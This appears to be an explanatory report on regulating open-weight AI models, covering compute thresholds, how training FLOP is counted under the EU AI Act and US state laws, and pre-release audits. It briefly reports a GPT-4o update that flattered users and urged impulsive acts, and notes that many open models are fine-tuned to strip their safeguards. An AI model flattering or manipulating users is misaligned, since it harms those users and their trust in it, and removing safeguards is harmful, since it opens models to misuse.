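# Compute tracking and model auditing requirements for open-weight AI models

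## Open-weight models and the two proposed tools

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, run and change. Governments and researchers often propose two tools for overseeing them. Compute tracking records how much computing power ("compute") developers use to train models, so that a regulator knows who is building a powerful one and roughly when. In model auditing, someone examines the model or the developer's conduct, preferably before the model's files go online. Parts of both tools are now law in some places, and other parts exist only as prototypes or proposals.

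### What a developer publishes

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The large model gpt-oss-120b, which the American company OpenAI published in August 2025, has 117 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The developer sets the weights through training, in which an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well.

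More training then shapes how the model answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually starts by training the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

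Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It usually takes far less computing than the original training, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Running a model once takes even less. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16. By contrast, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million chip-hours at early-2024 cloud prices. Much of the difficulty of governing open weights comes from this gap between the computing needed to make a model and the computing needed to use one.

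Developers can also let people use a model without releasing its weights. With ChatGPT, for example, the user's text goes to OpenAI's servers, which run the model and return the answer. Programmers get the same kind of access through an interface called an API. The company can read requests, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, or replace the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up these powers, because users can run the model on machines they choose and remove any filters that came with it.

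Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with a free licence and, besides its weights, whatever others need to study and rebuild it, such as the training code and information about the data. Most leading models described as open source do not meet this standard, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Meta called Llama 2 open source, for example, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited using its outputs to train other language models. The distinction matters to researchers and businesses, but it matters less for preventing misuse, since a person planning serious harm will not worry about breaching a licence.

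### From chips to modified copies

Training a frontier model takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can supply them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, that Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and that TSMC relied on machines from one supplier, ASML. Before training begins, chip sellers can see who is buying, and a government can block a sale, as the United States did with its October 2022 controls on exports to China.

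The training run comes next, in a data centre that may draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only about 140 centres of that size in 2023. The owner of the chips, often a cloud company renting them out, can cut the customer off. It is harder to see what the chips are computing. Most data centres also do other work, and most AI computing now goes into running models for users, so a busy data centre may not be training a model. A government learns more only if the developer or the cloud company reports it.

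Once training ends, the developer controls the weights, barring theft. It can test the model, retrain it, delay the release or cancel it. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to show them, unless a law gives an auditor the right to look. The developer can also widen access in steps. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. (This is the company's account of its own conduct, since Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework that reports it.)

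The release itself is an upload to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. The platform can count downloads and take the page down, but it has no power over files that people have already saved, and they can pass those files on directly. What anyone can see after that depends on where a copy runs:

- On a user's own computer, the developer sees nothing, and neither does any cloud company.
- On rented general-purpose cloud machines, the cloud company knows it has a customer, but the developer still sees nothing by default.
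- On a service built for hosting models, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, the host knows which model is running and could agree with the developer to monitor its use.

People then fine-tune their copies for a neglected language or a hospital's records, compress them to fit a smaller chip, or merge them with other models. Some deliberately remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Few people need the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Fixes spread less well, because nobody has to install a developer's corrected version, and a malicious user has good reason not to.

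Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive acts. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

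If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have done any of this for the copies already in circulation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that, after release, the company can neither add safeguards against a determined attacker nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. The GPT-4o episode is also a reason not to rely heavily on testing before release. The tests missed the fault, and OpenAI ended it with a rollback, which developers cannot do for open weights that others have already downloaded.

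### Why chips, and why before release

The case for tracking compute rests on the fact that a chip one developer is using is unavailable to everyone else, while data, algorithms and finished weights cost almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute practical to govern: large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can shut users out, computing power is measurable, and the supply chain depends on a handful of firms. The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic.

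Governments regulate most products by restricting harmful use. Sastry and colleagues expect any system for AI to include rules on use, but doubt that these would suffice against the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find all the machines running it, whereas training leaves a large footprint. Sastry and colleagues concede that tracking compute has weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, some narrow models may be dangerous despite modest training, and improvements made after training with little compute can change what a model can do. For open weights, tracking is also limited because it can alert a regulator that a model is coming but reveals little about where the copies go.

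Audits are meant to establish what a model can do, which compute tracking does not. People use the word "audit" for several exercises. A compliance audit independently checks whether a developer follows the law and its own published rules. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. A tampering test evaluates the model after the tester has modified it as a hostile user might.

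The tampering test is especially important for open-weight models, because an attacker will modify the published model before using it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of such models. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned versions of the model on biology and cybersecurity data so that they no longer refused requests, and concluded that even these versions fell short of what its own safety policy classes as high capability.

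The timing of an audit matters as much as its method, because before the upload a developer can still respond to a bad result by retraining the model, narrowing access or withholding the weights. After release, outside scrutiny becomes easier, since any researcher with suitable hardware can examine the files. The findings can then be used to warn users and improve the next model, but the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

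### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what closed models and other sources already allow. An open model that repeats facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia adds almost no risk, even if those facts are dangerous. The marginal risk may be large if the model helps a person do something that no search engine or closed model would have helped with.

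To estimate the risk that open models add, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for each kind of misuse. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The remaining steps cover the evidence of what open models add, how easy it would be to build new defences, and the assumptions behind the estimate. When they checked seven published misuse studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to demonstrate added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

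In their own two trial runs, in February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, many such models ran on a laptop or phone, and good defences were hard to find. These judgements apply to the time they were made. The estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

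Estimates of marginal risk also depend heavily on the baseline. A comparison with closed models has to account for how well their safeguards work in practice, which may be less well than their developers hope. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over repeated releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Comparing every new model only with the last one misses this total. Marginal risk also does not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

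### Where the proposals came from

Three documents from 2023 and 2024 set out most of the ideas. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, but did not claim this of any existing model. It recommended that developers assess before release how others might modify a model for misuse, and that they let testers fine-tune the model. Its options for governments included compulsory risk assessments, reports of dangerous capabilities, and access for government auditors before deployment.

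Sastry and colleagues then addressed compute in February 2024. Their options included requiring developers and cloud companies to report training compute, creating an international register of AI chips, and monitoring computing work without exposing its contents. They differed widely on which of these, if any, would be desirable, but they recommended excluding small-scale computing.

An executive order of October 2023 told the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of openly available model weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in 2024. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights at that time, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds fixed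 in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. Training compute could serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. NTIA added that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

NTIA advised the government to encourage audits and, where appropriate and lawful, to require them. For compulsory audits, it mainly had in mind closed models more capable than the best open ones, because it reasoned that open models will probably gain the same capabilities later. For open-weight models, it asked the government to define which ones should be tested before release, with public results where possible.

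The agency called the interval between the two a "policymaking runway" and considered restrictions most effective before a capability reaches an open model. That interval is now short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and by August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described it as only several months.

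## How the computing power used in training is counted

Several laws impose duties on developers once they use more than a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times as high, at 10^26. Developers estimate their training compute themselves, and the result depends on the formula they use and which parts of their work they have to include.

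The most detailed official instructions for counting training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers may use any method that gives a good enough estimate. The Commission describes two, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

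### The two formulas

The hardware formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips achieved. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

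The architecture formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same as the weights. D is the number of training tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

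The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large open-weight models instead use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee AI, the router picks 4 of 256 experts, and one further expert is always active. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that only 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for any one token.

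The inactive parameters take up memory but do no arithmetic on that token, so for these models P should be the number of active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, makes this substitution. The substitution also follows from the more general version of the Commission's formula, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

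### One model counted both ways

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is useful for practice because its developer disclosed the inputs to both formulas except utilisation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. The architecture formula gives:

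6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

In the hardware formula, N times L is 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations, so the two methods agree only if utilisation was about 33%. An outsider who assumed the 50% utilisation in the Commission's example would get 5.0 × 10^24, about 1.5 times the other method's result.

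A utilisation of 33% is plausible. Chips training a mixture-of-experts model spend a lot of time exchanging data, and *Hugging Carbon* cites measurements in which communication took 32% of training time and utilisation dropped from 32.5% to 27.9%. But the match does not independently confirm the estimate, because the 33% was calculated by assuming that the architecture formula is right. The chip-hours also include 119,000 hours spent teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 hours of later training, which the formula leaves out. Excluding those hours raises the implied utilisation to about 35%.

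Number formats are another source of error. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer cannot lower its count by training in 8 bits. But it must measure H and U against the same peak. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak, and combining that peak with the 16-bit utilisation of 33% would double the result.

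### A 2026 model just below the EU line

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its larger new model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below the EU threshold. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Trinity Large, with the same number of active parameters but 17 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^24.

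The hardware formula can also convert a compute total into chip-hours. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s as efficiently as it trained V3, training would have taken about 8.2 million chip-hours. A regulator with access to data-centre records could compare them with such an estimate.

The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training. If the later stages took more than about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

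V4-Pro also shows how much a compute estimate depends on disclosure. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and work out how many are active, but the files do not record how many tokens it was trained on. A model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. Without DeepSeek's figure, an outsider could not tell whether V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which puts it below the threshold, or 35 trillion, which puts it above.

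When a developer withholds the token count, outsiders must use the hardware formula, which needs the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation. Only the developer or its data centre is likely to have all three. Sirovatka and colleagues state that Trinity Large trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, but an estimate also needs the other two figures. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) points out that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, a family of open-weight models on which many other companies build. Those companies and regulators may not know whether a Qwen model has crossed a threshold.

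### What the EU count includes and leaves out

For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It uses a wider measure, cumulative compute, to decide whether a model falls into the systemic-risk class. This generally covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. The Commission adds specific rules for synthetic data and for weights taken from other models.

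Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the public cannot access the data, the developer has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

Generating synthetic training data can add a lot to the count. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data while preparing the training material for Trinity Large. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass. If the generating model had 8 billion active parameters (an assumption for illustration), 8 trillion tokens would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, adding a tenth to Trinity Large's count. With 70 billion active parameters, they would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP,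 adding more than 80%. Discarded drafts and processing source documents would add more.

The computing power used to generate synthetic data does not count if the developer makes that data public. The Commission excludes it because it may be impossible to distinguish the data from other public data. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

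Developers also have to count the compute used to produce any weights they merge or build on. Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute, but if each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. The annex does not explain how to count the compute when both models come from the same base. Counting the base once seems the sensible reading, since it was trained only once.

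The Commission lists several things that developers need not count:

- training the teacher model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if only the lessons that people drew from them carry over;
- training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during training;
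- repeating calculations to save memory.

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Counting evaluations, for example, would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. The exclusion for teacher models is harder to reconcile with the general rule, since distillation is meant to pass a teacher's capabilities on to a student.

For V4-Pro, the way DeepSeek combined its specialist models could determine whether the total exceeds the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* says that DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine them into one model. Suppose that training the specialists took 5 × 10^23 FLOP and distillation took 1 × 10^23 (both figures are invented). Under the Commission's rules, the specialists are teachers, so their training is excluded and the total is 9.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Including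 their training would raise the total to 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold. If DeepSeek had merged the specialists' weights instead of distilling them, their training would have counted and the model would also have exceeded the threshold.

The Commission also allows a margin of error, because some developers make their estimates before training ends. An estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. Within that margin, a developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could have used slightly less. For any estimate between those two figures, including the one for V4-Pro, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25.

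### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, according to the text reproduced by the policy database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

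New York and Illinois copied this clause almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls the threshold definitions in the three laws materially identical. None of the three laws contains a rule on synthetic data, merging or a margin of error.

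They do not mention distillation either, although the version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this provision, along with a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million.

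For example, a teacher model might take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student 8 × 10^24. The teacher would be a frontier model in all three states. New York's original law would also have covered the student if the teacher had cost enough to train, but the student is far below the threshold in the final text, and it is also below the EU's. Including the teacher's training would bring the student's total to 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds.

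Curl argues that California may need to count a teacher model's compute towards the total for the model distilled from it, because otherwise a developer could train a large model, distil it into a smaller one with similar abilities, and release only the smaller one, which would fall outside the law's scope. He concedes that tracing the teacher's compute would be difficult.

Curl reads SB 53 as probably counting the original model's training compute when a company fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. On that reading, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model for customer service, if that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the original compute does not count, companies could deploy models close to the frontier with little oversight.

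The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes has not done this. Illinois omits that phrase and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The states could therefore treat the same company differently, though the difference in wording may not matter.

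### Seven principles for closing the gaps

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, approach the problem from the other direction. They ask how a developer might make a capable model look small on paper, and propose seven principles that would make this harder without discouraging safety work:

1. Count everything the developer spends on the project. This includes preparing data, training teachers and exploring versions that the developer later drops. Otherwise developers could move their spending into whatever activities the rules exempt.
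2. Exclude open resources that the developer gets free from others. The compute behind them is often impossible to trace, and everyone else can use them too. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, regulators could still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check, because they might otherwise label ordinary improvements as safety work.
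4. Allow reasonable estimates. A developer that pays to query another company's closed model, for example, will rarely know how much computing each answer took.
5. Require itemised reports that explain the estimates and exemptions, much as companies have to document their financial accounts.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules. Text written by people costs money but takes no computing, while machine-generated text is cheap but takes a lot. With only one threshold, a developer could switch between the two.
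7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, as training methods change.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example of why all the computing power behind a model should be counted. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, and acknowledged that this left out earlier research and experiments. Casper, Bailey and Schreier add that the figure also omits the cost of the teacher, a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, and conclude that the real cost was much greater. The figure does omit the teacher, but DeepSeek had not reported what R1 cost, so "much greater" is an inference.

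They also criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would let developers leave out repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. In its later guidelines, the Commission largely agrees with the Forum on both points. The table compares how the Commission counts cumulative compute with what the seven principles would require.

| Computing spent on | European Commission | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
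|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, except training done only to reduce risks to society |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if it came free from others |
| Merged or inherited weights | Counts | Does not count if the weights came free from others |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher is someone else's open model |
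| Evaluations | Does not count | Counts, except tests done only to reduce risks to society |
| Failed experiments | Does not count if only the lessons carry over | Counts, with some grey areas for basic research |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Neither approach is stricter throughout. A company that builds on another developer's open-weight model would face a higher count under the Commission's rules, because the compute behind the original weights comes with them. A company that relies on its own teachers and experiments would face a higher count under the seven principles. The principles also leave open what to do when the open model was already above the threshold, which Casper, Bailey and Schreier consider a separate question for regulators. (The EU has its own rule for companies that modify an existing model.)

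Another option is to adjust for the compute saved by reusing a model, instead of tracing the teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They suggest adjusting for this when applying a threshold. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as up to 2 × 10^25. They make a similar proposal for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

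The advantage is that a regulator would need to know only that the developer used a teacher. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated saving. A saving of 20% means multiplying the count by 1.25, while a saving of 76% means multiplying it by more than four. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. For now, the estimates are too uncertain to decide whether a particular model is over a legal limit.

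Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The two criteria could conflict, because including teacher models and private synthetic data would close gaps in the count but make it depend even more on records that only the developer holds.

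## Which open models the laws cover, and which they exempt

The EU has an exemption for open-source models, but the most powerful ones do not qualify. In California, New York and Illinois, legal duties depend on training compute and revenue, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The US federal government left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme in August 2026, and three bills are pending in Congress. China mainly regulates AI services for the public, not the publication of weights.

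### The EU starts at 10^23 FLOP

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since that is hard to check, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb in its guidelines. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a written description.

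The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the architecture formula, a model of that size reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and a dense model with 8 billion parameters reaches it after about 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 33 times the threshold. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, but decided that the smallest models in its examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research.

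The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess isn't general-purpose, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can still do a wide range of tasks well.

A model given away for free can still fall under the Act. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission lists uploading the weights to a public repository as an example. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, even if it is based outside the EU, and not the platform that hosts it. If the developer's terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider.

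### What the open-source exemption lifts

Providers of general-purpose models have five main duties under the Act. The exemption removes three of them:

| Duty | With the open-source exemption |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | Lifted |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems | Lifted |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Lifted |
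| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Remains |

The last two duties remain because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The Commission justifies lifting the others by citing the economic value of open models and the transparency that publication already provides.

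To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 2 would fail because of its limit on monthly users. Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral released in July 2024, would fail because commercial users needed a separate licence.

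The licence for Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025, is harder to classify. It requires very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently. The Commission accepts terms that ensure attribution but rejects usage restrictions triggered by the number of users. A duty to display a name looks more like attribution than a usage restriction, though the guidelines do not settle the point.

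Developers can restrict access and use to a limited extent for safety reasons and still qualify for the exemption. They may verify users' identities, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Their licences may also prohibit uses, such as weapons development, that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

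The model must also be free in practice. The Commission treats the following as charging for it:

- free academic use combined with a fee for commercial use;
- paid support without which users cannot run or obtain the model;
- hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertisements;
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses the data solely for security.

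Developers may still sell optional services, including a premium version with more features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. Many open-weight companies earn money this way.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. It does not have to publish the training code or training data. The EU's test is therefore looser than the strict definition of open source, but many models advertised as open source would still fail it because of their licences.

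### Above 10^25 FLOP

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Even if it publishes the weights, the developer must then meet the three duties the exemption had lifted. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

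The developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. It must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold.

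The monitoring continues after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, including updates to a published model, as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If the later stages had added 1 × 10^23, the model would have qualified for the exemption on release, provided it met the other conditions. An update using another 3 × 10^23 would then push it over the threshold.

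A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evidence can include measured or forecast benchmark scores, along with details of the model's size, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

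This standard rises as the leading models improve. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the best closed models have used many times more. The company could submit test results showing that its model falls well short of the best ones. The Commission would consider those results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Two years earlier, the company would have had a weaker case for a model trained with the same compute, because fewer models were better.

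The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

A developer cannot avoid the classification by pointing to existing or planned safeguards. The Commission reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must continuously assess and reduce, and that safeguards count towards meeting these duties. The rule is particularly sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards after downloading the model, although the Commission does not make this argument.

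The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Using criteria in an annex to the Act, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes is high if a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test suits companies with customer accounts but is a poor measure of reach for open-weight models, because people who download a model from a public site often do not register with its developer. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

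The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Compute and revenue in the American states

California, New York and Illinois each use two tests. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in annual revenue, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the revenue test applies only to large frontier developers, so a small company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is still covered, but with lighter duties.

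California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds annual independent audits for large developers from 2028. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

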